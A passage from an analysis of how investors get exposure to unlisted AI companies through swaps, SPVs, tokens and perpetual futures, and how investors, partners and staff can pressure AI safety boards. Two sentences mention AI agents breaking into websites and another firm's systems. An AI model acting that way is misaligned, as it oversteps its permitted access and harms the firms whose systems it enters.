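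The larger uncertainty is whether the Foundation's special rights will survive the listing unchanged. Companies often rewrite their charters when they go public, as Anthropic did. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights will remain. The company needs the Foundation's consent to remove the Class N powers, and the Foundation must give the California attorney general at least 21 days' notice before agreeing. The notice gives the attorney general time to investigate and go to court, but no power to veto the change. The Foundation's board can also give up the Foundation's Class N stock altogether, and most of its members also sit on the company's board.

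## Getting exposure to an AI company before it lists

OpenAI's limits on transferring its shares stop dealers from hedging a swap in the usual way, and Anthropic's did the same until November. Investors still bet on both companies, sometimes through shares that the companies could refuse to recognize and sometimes through methods that required no shares.

### Why dealers avoid private companies

A dealer that can't buy shares to hedge a swap has to take the other side of the client's bet. Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion on 28 May, according to CoinMarketCap (2026). If the later figure includes the $65 billion raised in that round, existing shares gained about 137%. A dealer that wrote a $100 million swap on those shares in February without a hedge would have owed its client about $137 million by the end of May, while earning $500,000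 a year at a spread of half a percentage point.

Shares were scarce even for buyers willing to pay more. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* that private trades in July implied that Anthropic was worth $1.2 trillion, but that almost nobody would sell.

Occasional private trades are also a poor basis for daily margin calls. In August the hedge fund Situational Awareness sold its Anthropic stake at a 20% discount on a 12-hour deadline (Dina, 2026, *Situational Awareness sold its Anthropic stake at a 20% discount*). A rushed sale may be weak evidence of what the shares were worth, but a dealer closing out a failed client would also be selling in a rush. On a $100 million swap, a 20% disagreement about the price is $20 million, the holder's entire margin at the 20% rate used earlier. The two sides could agree to use only funding-round prices, but then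 the dealer might go months without being able to ask for more collateral.

A dealer that finds a seller usually still needs the company's permission. According to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026), most start-ups require board approval for sales of common stock, and many have a right of first refusal, which lets them buy the shares on the terms an outside buyer has offered. A board has little reason to approve a sale to a dealer that wants the shares only as a hedge.

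### A shareholder who sells the return

An existing shareholder can write the contract more easily than a dealer because the shareholder already owns the shares needed to hedge it. Equidate, a San Francisco firm later renamed Forge Global, built a business on such contracts with shareholders in 2014. The SEC's *In the Matter of Equidate, Inc. and Equidate Holdings LLC* (2016) describes how the business worked.

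Equidate signed one contract with the shareholder, often an employee of a start-up, and another with an investor. The investor paid cash up front, which Equidate passed to the shareholder. An affiliated broker took a 5% commission from each side. In return, the shareholder promised to pay the value of a set number of shares when the company listed, was sold or paid a dividend. After a listing, the shareholder owed the shares' market price. Once the company's transfer restrictions ended, either the shareholder or Equidate could choose to settle in shares instead.

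Suppose an employee sells the return on 10,000 shares for $50 a share and receives $500,000, ignoring commission. If the company lists and the shares trade at $83, the employee owes $830,000, which is what the shares are worth. If the company fails, the employee owes nothing and keeps the $500,000. Either way, the employee has passed on the gains and losses but still owns the shares and can vote them.

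The SEC called this arrangement "similar to the operation of a total return swap". Because the investor paid the full price upfront, there was no financing charge or margin, so nobody needed a daily share price.

The investor needed the employee to pay, perhaps years later. A lender in that position would normally ask for a pledge over the shares so that it could seize them after a default. But companies often restrict pledges as well as sales, and Equidate's contract stated that it did not encumber the shares. Equidate also owed investors only what it collected from shareholders. If an employee had spent the money and sold the shares to someone else, the investor could be left with nothing.

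A large corporate shareholder, such as Amazon in the earlier example, would be a safer counterparty than an employee. But it may need the AI company's goodwill for its chip sales or cloud contracts, so it has more to lose if the company objects.

Equidate designed its contracts to avoid companies' transfer restrictions. The SEC did not decide in its order whether the contracts did so. It objected that Equidate had sold swaps to people who were not wealthy enough to buy them legally. Equidate's lawyers had wrongly advised that the contracts were not swaps, and by the end of 2015 the company had arranged more than $13 million of them. It paid an $80,000 penalty.

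### What Anthropic and OpenAI declared void

On 12 May 2026 Anthropic revised a warning about unauthorized share sales first published in February. News reports that week paired it with a similar warning from OpenAI, although OpenAI's page is dated 16 July 2025.

Anthropic (2026) declared that any unapproved transfer of its stock "or any interest in Anthropic stock" is void. It also barred special purpose vehicles (SPVs), companies set up to pool investors' money and hold a single investment. OpenAI (2025) required written consent for any direct or indirect transfer.

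| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What is void without consent | Any sale or transfer of stock or an interest in it, including any transfer to an SPV | Any transfer, including a pledge or encumbrance |
| Instruments named | SPVs, funds offering indirect access, "forward contracts", tokenized securities | Share sales, SPVs, tokenized interests, "forward" contracts, "other forms of purported economic interests" |
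| Swaps named? | No | No |

In a forward contract, a shareholder promises to deliver shares later, usually after the company lists. A tokenized security exists as a tradable digital token on a blockchain.

OpenAI's phrase about economic interests seems broad enough to include a swap. Anthropic's "any interest in Anthropic stock" is less clear, because a cash-settled swap entitles its holder to money from the other party, not to the shares. More importantly, the restrictions work through the companies' bylaws and their agreements with shareholders. A shareholder who writes a swap may be breaking those terms, and OpenAI warns that a violation could invalidate the underlying equity. But two hedge funds that write a swap with each other and own no OpenAI shares haven't agreed to those terms, and they hold no equity that OpenAI could invalidate.

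The restrictions may not always bind even shareholders. Axios notes that under Delaware law, a restriction imposed after someone has bought shares binds that shareholder only if they agree to it. However, Datawallet's *How to Trade Tokenized Anthropic Futures (Pre-IPO)* cites the crypto lawyer Gabriel Shapiro on Anthropic's choice of the word "void" rather than "voidable". A court can sometimes uphold a voidable transfer, for example to protect a buyer who acted in good faith, but a void transfer never took effect, so everyone who bought later in the chain may have bought nothing.

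In May Anthropic named eight trading platforms, including Hiive and Forge (formerly Equidate). Hiive and Forge told Axios that they handle only transfers the company has approved. Anthropic also wrote that outsiders selling its shares to the public were "likely either engaged in fraud" or offering something that might be worthless (Quartz, 2026). By October it had dropped the reference to fraud from that sentence and named only one firm, Unicorns Exchange. Axios had expected little enforcement because a legal fight with small investors could delay the IPO.

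### Pooled vehicles, tokens and perpetual futures

Investors who couldn't get a swap had three main substitutes.

| | What stands behind it | Who can cancel it | Who votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled vehicle | Shares, or a contract with a shareholder | The AI company can refuse to recognize a transfer to the vehicle | The vehicle's manager if it is the registered owner; otherwise the original shareholder |
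| Token backed by a vehicle | A claim on the vehicle | The AI company can undermine the vehicle's claim; the token's issuer can also fail | As for the vehicle, and normally not the token holder |
| Synthetic perpetual future | Other traders' collateral | The AI company has nothing to cancel; a platform or regulator can close the market | Nobody, because the contract involves no shares |

Pooled vehicles include better-known funds as well as obscure SPVs. Datawallet lists Fundrise's Innovation Fund, which had more than 20% of its assets in Anthropic before the listing. Some SPVs, by contrast, own no shares and only have a contract with an approved shareholder, much as Equidate did. Axios describes these SPVs as nearly impossible for companies to police.

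Tokens add another layer on top of the SPV. PreStocks, the best-known issuer, sold tokens on the Solana blockchain that were each supposed to correspond to one share in an SPV. Redeeming them could take weeks and depended on the SPV's ability to sell its shares. Even a listing does not guarantee a supply of shares. When Anthropic went public, Binance Wallet could not meet demand for its tokens tied to the offering and promised customers refunds and free tokens, according to *Crypto platform's plan to offer tokenized shares for Anthropic IPO* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

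A perpetual future is closer to a total-return swap. A buyer gains when the contract's price rises and loses when it falls, and the contract has no end date. On the other side is a seller with the opposite position, rather than a dealer with hedge shares. Since no expiry date forces the contract's price to match the company's value, platforms use regular funding payments to pull the two together. In simplified form:

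Funding rate ∝ (contract price − reference price) ÷ reference price

When the rate is positive, buyers pay sellers, which discourages buying and pushes the contract's price down. When it is negative, sellers pay buyers. The reference price for a listed stock comes from the exchange, but for a private company the platform has to estimate it from sources such as private share sales.

Denk and Shehdula found in *Gain exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI before the IPO* that prices of perpetual futures on both companies anticipated the terms of their next funding rounds before those terms became public. In principle, a dealer could use such prices to set margin on a private swap. But trading was only about $100,000 a day, so someone with a large swap could afford to manipulate the prices.

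The prices of these contracts can also swing sharply on their own. On 28 May 2026 a perpetual future on SpaceX, then still private, fell from $2,277 to about $1,254 within half an hour and then recovered to around $2,174, according to The Block's *Ventuals to compensate traders after pre-IPO SpaceX perps plunge 45% on Hyperliquid* (2026). The fall triggered forced sales in hundreds of accounts, and Ventuals, which ran the contract, promised compensation. A trader who buys with three times leverage loses their whole stake if the price falls by a third, so the recovery came too late to help such traders.

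Trading grew greatly before Anthropic's listing. Allium, the blockchain data firm where Denk and Shehdula work, counted $2.4 billion of trading in Anthropic perpetuals across five venues. The positions open at any one time were much smaller, and Datawallet put them at $5.8 million on the platform Hyperliquid in May.

### How prices reacted to the warnings

The warnings in May roughly tested how much each instrument depended on the companies' consent. On 11 May the PreStocks token for Anthropic reached a record $1,409.99, according to CoinGecko's *Anthropic PreStocks*. The Block's *Anthropic, OpenAI tokenized PreStocks on Solana plunge after unauthorized equity transfer warnings* (2026) reported that by the morning of 13 May it had fallen about 38%, to around $879, and the OpenAI token had fallen about 46%, to $1,080. By early summer the Anthropic token traded at roughly half its peak.

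The token's claim on Anthropic shares had lost value, but investors had not turned against Anthropic itself. The company raised money at a $965 billion valuation 16 days after its warning.

As Denk and Shehdula point out, perpetuals did not need either company to recognize a transfer. They kept trading. Soon after the warnings, Datawallet quoted the Hyperliquid contract on Anthropic at $1,097, about 16% above its reference price of $943. Buyers would have been unlikely to pay that premium if they thought Anthropic could void the contract. But one price does not show whether the perpetual also fell on 12 May, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of prices before and after.

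The size of the tokens' fall is also hard to interpret. All the Anthropic tokens together were worth only about $8.3 million after the drop, so a few sellers could have moved the price a long way. The tokens had also been expensive, at one point implying that Anthropic was worth more than $1.3 trillion, so some of the fall may have been a correction that was coming anyway. OpenAI's token fell further than Anthropic's even though OpenAI's page was dated ten months earlier, so many holders probably hadn't understood the risk until the news reports.

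### Who may buy a swap in the United States

A swap that doesn't require either party to hold shares can avoid the AI company's restrictions and still break American law. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, anyone selling a swap on a single company's stock to a person who is not an "eligible contract participant" must register the offering and trade the swap on a national securities exchange. Individuals need at least $5 million, and often $10 million, in discretionary investments to qualify. Hedge funds and banks usually qualify easily, so they can agree a swap privately. Smaller investors can get exposure through the listed funds that hold swaps on Anthropic, because the fund is the party to the swap and its customers buy registered fund shares on an exchange.

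In 2015, the SEC applied this rule to a purely synthetic bet on private companies. Gerrit Hall and Elaine Ou had turned Sand Hill Exchange from a fantasy-sports game for start-ups into a website where people traded with real money. Each contract paid $1 for every $1 billion a company was worth when it listed, merged or dissolved. Someone who paid $8 for a contract on a company that then listed at $10 billion would make $2. Sand Hill could offer contracts on companies such as Uber and Pinterest without owning their shares or getting their permission.

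About 83 people deposited a total of $5,400 with Sand Hill Exchange and made trades worth about $10,000, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Sand Hill Exchange, Gerrit Hall, and Elaine Ou* (2015). Sand Hill had displayed invented prices and trading volumes, but the violations it settled concerned selling swaps to ineligible people without registering the swaps or selling them through an exchange. The contracts counted as swaps on securities because their payouts depended on the value of the companies' stock, or on events such as a listing that directly affected the companies' finances. Sand Hill closed the market after about seven weeks, refunded its users and paid a $20,000 penalty. The SEC (2015) said it had acted before investors were harmed.

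Regulators have since taken the same approach to tokens. In July 2025 SEC commissioner Hester Peirce (2025), in *Enchanting, but Not Magical*, warned that a token could be a swap if it did not give its holder legal and beneficial ownership of the underlying share. In January 2026 SEC staff (2026) distinguished tokens that represent an interest in shares held by a custodian from synthetic tokens, which only track a share's value. If a synthetic token is a swap, the limits on selling it to ordinary investors apply in full. The staff added that such swaps typically carry no voting or information rights. Their statement has no legal force but is a good guide to what the agency would challenge.

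Sellers may also be able to offer a debt security whose repayment tracks a share. Such a security can fall outside the definition of a swap, although it has much the same economic effect and must still follow ordinary securities law. Calling a contract a note, as Equidate did with both of its contracts, is not enough, because the law treats a contract according to its economic reality.

The rules are still changing. In May 2026 SEC staff delayed a planned exemption for tokenized stocks, partly because of concern about outsiders issuing tokens without a company's approval (Le, 2026, *SEC Delays Tokenized Stocks Exemption*). Peirce said the proposal would not cover synthetic tokens. By August the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most other derivatives, were jointly asking for comments on how to define swaps (Faridi, 2026, *Hyperliquid Policy Center Calls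 On SEC And CFTC For Clearer Rules*).

In November the CFTC allowed perpetual futures on individual American stocks to trade on registered exchanges. Kalshi, a prediction market, launched several the same day, and an industry group sued, according to *The CFTC Cleared Perpetual Futures on Individual U.S. Stocks to Trade* (2026). Law360's *SEC, Platforms Back CFTC In Stock Perpetuals Challenge* reports that the SEC has sided with the CFTC in that case. If the approval survives the lawsuit, ordinary Americans could trade a perpetual on Anthropic without a swap or a fund. A perpetual on OpenAI would normally have to wait until the company lists, because the law on such futures generally requires the underlying stock to be registered with the SEC.

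### What a company can and can't block

A private AI company has the most control over who becomes a registered shareholder. It can refuse to record a transfer, which denies an outsider the votes, dividends and information that come with its shares. It can also refuse to recognize a pledge, which makes a swap with an existing shareholder riskier for the investor, and it can threaten the shareholder with losing the shares. Such threats work only if the company learns of the swap, and a cash-settled contract between an employee and a hedge fund need not appear in the company's records, even when the employee makes a payment under it.

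An unlisted AI company can do almost nothing about a swap on its shares between two outsiders. If no shares back the swap, it cannot shift any votes, so it should worry a safety board less than a swap by an employee who holds shares. The employee still votes those shares while someone else takes their gains and losses.

Once an AI company lists, it loses much of its control over who holds its shares, because dealers can buy them on an exchange without asking its board.

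## How investors without votes can still influence a board

A safety board can hold every vote that matters and still give in to pressure, because the company also needs money, computing power and staff, and the people who provide them can withdraw. OpenAI's board gave in to such pressure in November 2023.

### OpenAI in November 2023

At the time, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and no investor had a vote on who sat on it. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no seat on the board. Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher.

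On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. Brockman, whom the board had removed as its chair, resigned the same day.

Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. On Sunday night the board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new research group.

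On Monday, OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the whole board resigned. More than 500 of about 770 employees signed at first, and the total soon passed 700. Sutskever also signed, three days after voting to dismiss Altman. The letter said that Microsoft had assured the staff of jobs, and Microsoft's chief technology officer later publicly promised to match their pay.

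Late on Tuesday 21 November, the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the software executive Bret Taylor and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined. Microsoft then received an observer seat but still had no vote.

### Why the board gave way

Many of the people who signed the letter had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation earlier that year. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, which gave employees who had planned to sell a financial reason to sign. The sale went ahead after Altman's return.

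But the letter doesn't show how many people signed for that reason. Toner said on *The TED AI Show* in 2024 that staff had heard they faced a choice between Altman's return and the destruction of the company. She mentioned the share sale as one motive, along with loyalty to colleagues and belief in the work. Someone who didn't care about money could have signed to save a project they thought was important.

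The conduct of OpenAI's board is a competing explanation. The board dismissed Altman, a popular chief executive, without preparing the staff, warning its main partner or giving a reason that outsiders could judge. The law firm WilmerHale, which later reviewed the decision for OpenAI, found that the directors had acted within their discretion but in a hurry, without making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. If the board had published specific evidence, it might have kept the support of more employees.

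The review also attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concern about AI safety, as Stokel-Walker notes. Its findings aren't conclusive, because the new board oversaw the review and OpenAI published only a summary. Still, the events of November 2023 are poor evidence of how investors and staff would react if a board held back a dangerous model and explained why.

The OpenAI case suggests that a board's legal control can be useless when the staff are ready to leave together. Microsoft made their threat to leave credible by offering them jobs and enough computing power to continue their work, and it didn't need votes to do that. An investor whose only link to OpenAI was a swap could have lost just as much money but would have had nothing comparable to offer the staff.

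### What a cloud partner has that a swap holder lacks

| Source of pressure | Swap holder | Cloud partner with non-voting stock |
|---|---|---|
| New capital | The swap supplies none | Can supply or refuse it |
| Computing power | None | Can supply it and set conditions |
| Employees' wealth | Can affect it only through the share price | Can also offer jobs or buy employees' shares |
| Share price | Can end the swap, so that the dealer sells | Can sell a much larger stake |
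| Lawsuits over the balancing duty | Has to buy real shares first | Can sue if its stake is large enough |
| A threat to obtain votes | Can try to buy the hedge shares | Can buy voting stock if its agreements allow |

Neither kind of investor may have to persuade the safety board. Stokel-Walker reports that under OpenAI's framework for assessing dangerous models, the chief executive or someone designated in his place makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. At Anthropic, according to Sharma, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessments and release plans are adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) must both approve the assessment if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the risk. In other cases, an investor who wants a faster release can get it by convincing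 management, provided the board doesn't step in.

### New money and computing power

A swap gives the company no money, because the dealer hedges by buying shares from existing shareholders, who keep the proceeds. The swap holder therefore can't pressure the board by threatening to stop funding the company.

Of the two companies, OpenAI is more exposed to pressure from investors, because it has heavy losses and its funding round is still short of its target. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who serve on both the Foundation's board and the company's, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". In September 2026 OpenAI added a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer, which adds one more person at those meetings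 whose job is not to run the business.

Anthropic has much less reason to fear that investors will refuse to provide new capital in the near term. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the listing, and Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from the public offering and the accompanying private sale. These sums total about three and a half times the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year after September.

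Sharma suggests that boards test their finances against a 90-day delay before approving a launch. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. Even if a delay eliminated an entire quarter's revenue, the loss would be less than 7% of that cash. Anthropic can afford to hold back a model for three months, but it could not stop for several years without breaking or renegotiating some of its longer-term computing commitments.

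Those commitments give its suppliers a different kind of leverage. Rijo found in the exhibits to Anthropic's filing that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic redacted in the public copies. By the listing, $20 billion of Google's conditional financing remained, and Google's stock purchase reduced that to $10 billion. If the revenue conditions still apply, a safety delay that cut sales could cost Anthropic some of this money even if no one at Google asked for a faster release.

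A supplier can also charge a customer more interest during a breach of contract. Under its contract with Anthropic, Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of cash for chip rent. The notes normally carry 9% interest, but those issued during a "Breach Period" carry 13%. On $10 billion of notes, the difference is $400 million a year. Based on the published terms, a delayed model does not appear to put Anthropic in breach by itself, but a long loss of revenue would make it harder for Anthropic to pay its bills on time.

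Suppliers have reasons to be careful with this power. If Amazon cut off Anthropic's computing, it would lose a large customer and damage its own holding, worth well over $100 billion. Zinner found no evidence that any supplier had used its contracts to pressure Anthropic. Suppliers are more likely to influence the board because directors plan around their conditions without being warned.

### Employees and their shares

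The 2023 letter worked because OpenAI could not train models without the people who signed it. Anthropic depends on its researchers in the same way, and its listing has made their shares easier to value and, once any restrictions on selling end, easier to sell. They can see each day how a board decision has affected their savings. A large swap moves the share price, which gives its holder some influence over the researchers, but the effect on any one board decision is indirect and hard to control.

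Anthropic's employees also have a formal role that OpenAI's staff lacked. Only one LTBT seat, called the "designated" seat, needs additional approval. If the trust wants to fill it, or to remove its occupant without alleging misconduct, a board committee can withhold approval and send the decision to an employee vote, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). If the trust wanted to fill the seat with someone who would delay a lucrative model, employees could end up deciding whether the trust had its majority.

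Employees can also push for caution. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development and promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access inside the company. Coxon's resignation probably contributed, but it followed a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into websites, so the timing alone doesn't show how much it contributed.

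The Associated Press reports that Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. That weakens their personal motive to protect the share price but doesn't remove it, because a founder who plans to donate a fortune will have more to give if the stock goes up.

### The share price and public campaigns

Although a swap brings the company no cash, the dealer's hedge purchases can raise the share price. Traders often estimate the size of this effect with a rule of thumb called the square-root law:

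Price change ≈ σ × √(Q ÷ V)

Here σ is the stock's typical daily move, Q is the number of shares the dealer buys, and V is the number that trade in a day. For a stock that typically moves 4% a day, buying a quarter of a day's volume would raise the price by about 4% × √0.25, or 2%. Some of that rise usually fades after the buying stops. A dealer that can offset the swap against another client's short position may not need to buy any shares.

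A higher share price helps the company only when it sells new shares or pays for something with shares. If Anthropic sold $10 billion of new stock while the price was 2% higher, it would issue about 2% fewer new shares, saving existing shareholders roughly $200 million. The price support lasts only as long as the swap. When the holder ends the contract, the dealer sells its shares, which pushes the price down.

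A swap holder could threaten to close its position if the board delays a model. Against a company of Anthropic's size, this threat is weak unless the swap is very large, and the holder would bear much of the cost of selling into a falling market. A cloud partner could do far more damage by selling its stock, though it would also lose more. Other investors would wonder why a company that sees Anthropic's computing orders was selling.

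Public campaigns may suit a swap holder better. An investor can publish a letter calling the board too cautious, and directors may worry that other shareholders agree. But the company often can't check how much exposure the investor has, or whether the investor also holds a position that gains if the company's value falls. A partner such as Amazon rarely needs to campaign in public, because it can speak directly to the chief executive.

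Investors who expected caution may react less when it comes. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the stock because of the company's duty to balance profit against public benefit. To the extent that they did, the price already allows for a few expensive delays, and each delay should surprise investors less. Anthropic's record fundraising shows no obvious sign of a discount, but nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without the duty.

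### Lawsuits

In 2023, three days after Altman's dismissal, Reuters reported that some of OpenAI's investors were also exploring legal action against the board. Their grounds for suing were weak because OpenAI had warned them in its investment terms that its duty to its mission came ahead of any duty to make a profit.

Investors in a public benefit corporation have somewhat more leverage, because directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the company's public benefit. To sue over how directors do this, shareholders must hold at least 2% of the company under Delaware law, or about $25 billion at OpenAI's latest valuation. Few investors could meet that threshold alone. Microsoft could, and the Japanese group SoftBank probably could too, since it expected to hold about $65 billion of OpenAI by October, according to *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026).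 Once OpenAI lists, a $2 million holding will be enough.

A swap doesn't count toward the minimum, but a hedge fund with a $1 billion swap on Anthropic could easily afford to buy $2 million of shares as well. Delaware generally requires people who sue on a company's behalf to have owned shares when the directors made the decision, so the fund would need to buy before the directors decided on the delay. It would also need to buy slightly more than the minimum in case the share price fell.

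Winning is harder than getting into court, because Delaware law gives informed directors without a conflict of interest wide discretion. Striking the wrong balance also does not normally count as disloyalty, so directors are unlikely to pay damages themselves. A test result showing that a model could help someone build a weapon would make a delay very easy to defend. A shareholder who thinks the board is being reckless could sue under the same low threshold, but would face the same generous standard.

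Enforcing the LTBT's own rules takes a much larger stake. Sharma reports that outside investors must have held at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year and must keep it throughout the case. That 10% excludes the founders' special share. If Class A is about 70% of Anthropic's stock, as assumed earlier, 10% of it would be worth about $70 billion at a valuation of $1 trillion. Amazon is the largest partner, but its Class N shares carry no general vote, so they would not help it qualify any more than a swap would.

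Swap holders may have a better chance with a fraud claim. In *Parkcentral v. Porsche* (2014), hedge funds with swaps on Volkswagen stock sued Porsche for allegedly hiding its plan to take over Volkswagen. The federal appeals court in New York dismissed the case because the events were predominantly foreign, not because the funds held swaps. Courts have not settled whether a similar claim could succeed against an American company. Such a claim would concern what the company told investors, so a board that delayed a model and was honest about the delay would have little to fear.

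### The threat to obtain votes

CSX's managers worried that TCI could turn its swaps into shares before a vote. That threat is weaker at Anthropic, where the founders can outvote all the Class A shareholders combined. But 凤凰网 reports that if the founders can't form a majority among themselves, their special share is voted in proportion to the ordinary shareholders' votes. Investors with most of the Class A votes would then decide who fills the three ordinary board seats.

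A dealer's part of the general vote would effectively double during such a split. A fund that expected the founders to fall out could build its position cheaply through swaps, then try to buy the hedge shares when the dispute became public. It would still face the LTBT's four directors, unless the designated seat was empty or in dispute at the same time.

The fund's swap dealer might also be unwilling to help. Anthropic named Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley among the banks running its offering, and both are major swap dealers. A bank that hopes to manage Anthropic's next share sale has a reason not to help a client fight the company's founders.

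### Companies that slowed down anyway

Companies don't always give in to pressure from investors. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took the lead with the public. Holding Claude back probably cost Anthropic a lot of money, but the company was small then, with few customers waiting and much lower expenses.

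In early 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its limits on the US military's use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, putting a contract worth up to $200 million at risk. Investors stayed with the company, and its valuation more than doubled between February and May. That is encouraging, but the contract was tiny compared with the company's other business, and delaying its best model would cost far more.

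OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has also delayed models, according to its chair, Zico Kolter. Altman told *Time* in August 2026 that the company was slowing down and that safety mattered more than momentum (ThePrint, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down*, 2026). Kolter's sworn account of particular delays is stronger evidence than Altman's general statement in an interview. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will not slow its development unless the rest of the industry does, so Amodei's call for a slower pace is not yet a promise to give up revenue.

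### OpenAI's decision not to list in 2026

In September 2026 Sam Altman gave safety as the reason for postponing OpenAI's IPO, which could have been one of the largest share sales in history (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, Axios). He told *Fortune* that it would be an "ill-advised moment" to go public "given everything happening with safety". He said the company had work to do on safety and with governments, and that he was happy to do it while OpenAI was private.

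Altman had made a version of this argument in June 2023, when he said that OpenAI might have to make "a very strange decision" that investors would dislike (Shin, 2023, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public now*). So he did not invent the concern in 2026 to explain a failed listing.

The timing fits a commercial explanation better. Fortune (2025) cited an October 2025 Reuters report that OpenAI's finance chief was aiming for a 2027 listing. By June 2026, OpenAI was leaning toward that year. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, lists the fall in SpaceX's shares after its offering as a top consideration at the time and describes markets as choppy. Dina adds that Altman was reportedly holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. All this came before the September interview.

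Price doesn't fully explain why OpenAI did not list. By September it was asking private investors for a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, well above the figure Altman had reportedly wanted, though it had not yet found buyers at that price. Safety and financial concerns also both weighed against listing that month, because a company whose agents had recently broken into another firm's systems would have found it awkward to sell shares to the public.

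The delay had financial costs. SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13% after the June reports, and OpenAI put off one of the two events that could release Amazon's further $35 billion. However, OpenAI probably would have waited until 2027 even without any new concern about safety, so the decision is weak evidence that it will give up money for its mission. Investors also still influence OpenAI while it is private. By December, it had cut both the amount it was trying to raise and the valuation it sought, after investors objected to the price.

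## When the people who hold the votes pass on the risk

A shareholder can also shed risk while keeping its votes by taking out a short swap, which pays it when the share price falls and costs it money when the price rises. Founders and foundations have more reason to do this than most investors, because they may have nearly all their wealth in one company that they want to keep controlling.

### A foundation that swaps out half its stake

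Suppose a foundation owns 26% of a company worth $500 billion, roughly the OpenAI Foundation's position at the restructuring. Its stake is worth $130 billion. The foundation uses a total-return swap to pass the return on half of its shares, worth $65 billion, to a dealer. By Hu and Black's measure, the foundation's net economic ownership falls from 26% to 13%. It still votes 26% of the shares and keeps any special right to appoint directors.

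The table shows how the foundation would fare if a board decision took 10%, or $50 billion, off the company's value.

| Part of the company swapped out | Votes | Exposure | Effect on the foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% | −$13.0 billion |
| 13% | 26% | 13% | −$6.5 billion |
| 26% | 26% | 0% | $0 |
| 39% | 26% | −13% | +$6.5 billion |

In the last row the foundation has swapped out more shares than it owns, so it profits when the company does badly. The general formula is:

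Cost to the foundation = (f − h) × L

Here f is the fraction of the company it owns, h the fraction it has swapped out, and L the company's loss.

Lowering the foundation's share of a loss can let it follow its mission. Suppose that delaying a dangerous model would cost the company $50 billion, and that the foundation's directors would give up as much as $10 billion of its money to avoid the danger. The delay would cost the foundation $13 billion without the swap, so the directors would release the model. The swap cuts that cost to $6.5 billion, so they would wait.

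The swap also makes bad decisions less expensive for the foundation. Suppose the directors want the company to buy a friend's failing business. The purchase would destroy $20 billion of value, and the directors would let the foundation lose up to $4 billion to make it happen. The foundation would lose $5.2 billion without the swap, so they would drop the idea, but with the swap it would lose only $2.6 billion, so they would go ahead. Whether the hedge does any good depends on what the directors want once money matters less to them.

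A foundation's economic exposure also affects how it values its own powers. Law professor Jesse Fried told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure kept it from listing at a reasonable valuation, the company might ask the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement. If weaker foundation powers raised a $1.25 trillion valuation by 5%, a foundation with 22% of the stock would gain about $13.8 billion by agreeing to them. If it had swapped out the returns on half its stake, it would gain half as much and have less reason to agree.

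The usual financial reason to hedge is that a charity shouldn't depend on one stock. This could soon matter at Anthropic too. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported that the company would put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, separate from the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). At a valuation of $1 trillion, the fund would hold $50 billion of Anthropic stock. But the fund may support workers who lose their jobs to AI, and more people will probably lose their jobs if AI companies do very well. The stock would then be worth most when the fund most needed money, which is a reason to keep some of it.

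### Why a hedge this large is difficult

The dealer in this example would have to offset its exposure to 13% of the company, either by finding clients who want the long side or by selling borrowed shares. Neither is easy with $65 billion of stock, especially in an unlisted company.

A rising share price is the greater danger for the foundation, because it then owes the dealer cash. Anthropic's stock rose about 40% between its close on 20 November and its record on 4 December. A rise like that on a $65 billion swap would mean a margin call of almost $26 billion within two weeks. The foundation's shares would have gained just as much, but it would have to sell some or borrow against them to pay. If it pledged shares to the dealer and then defaulted, it could lose them and their votes.

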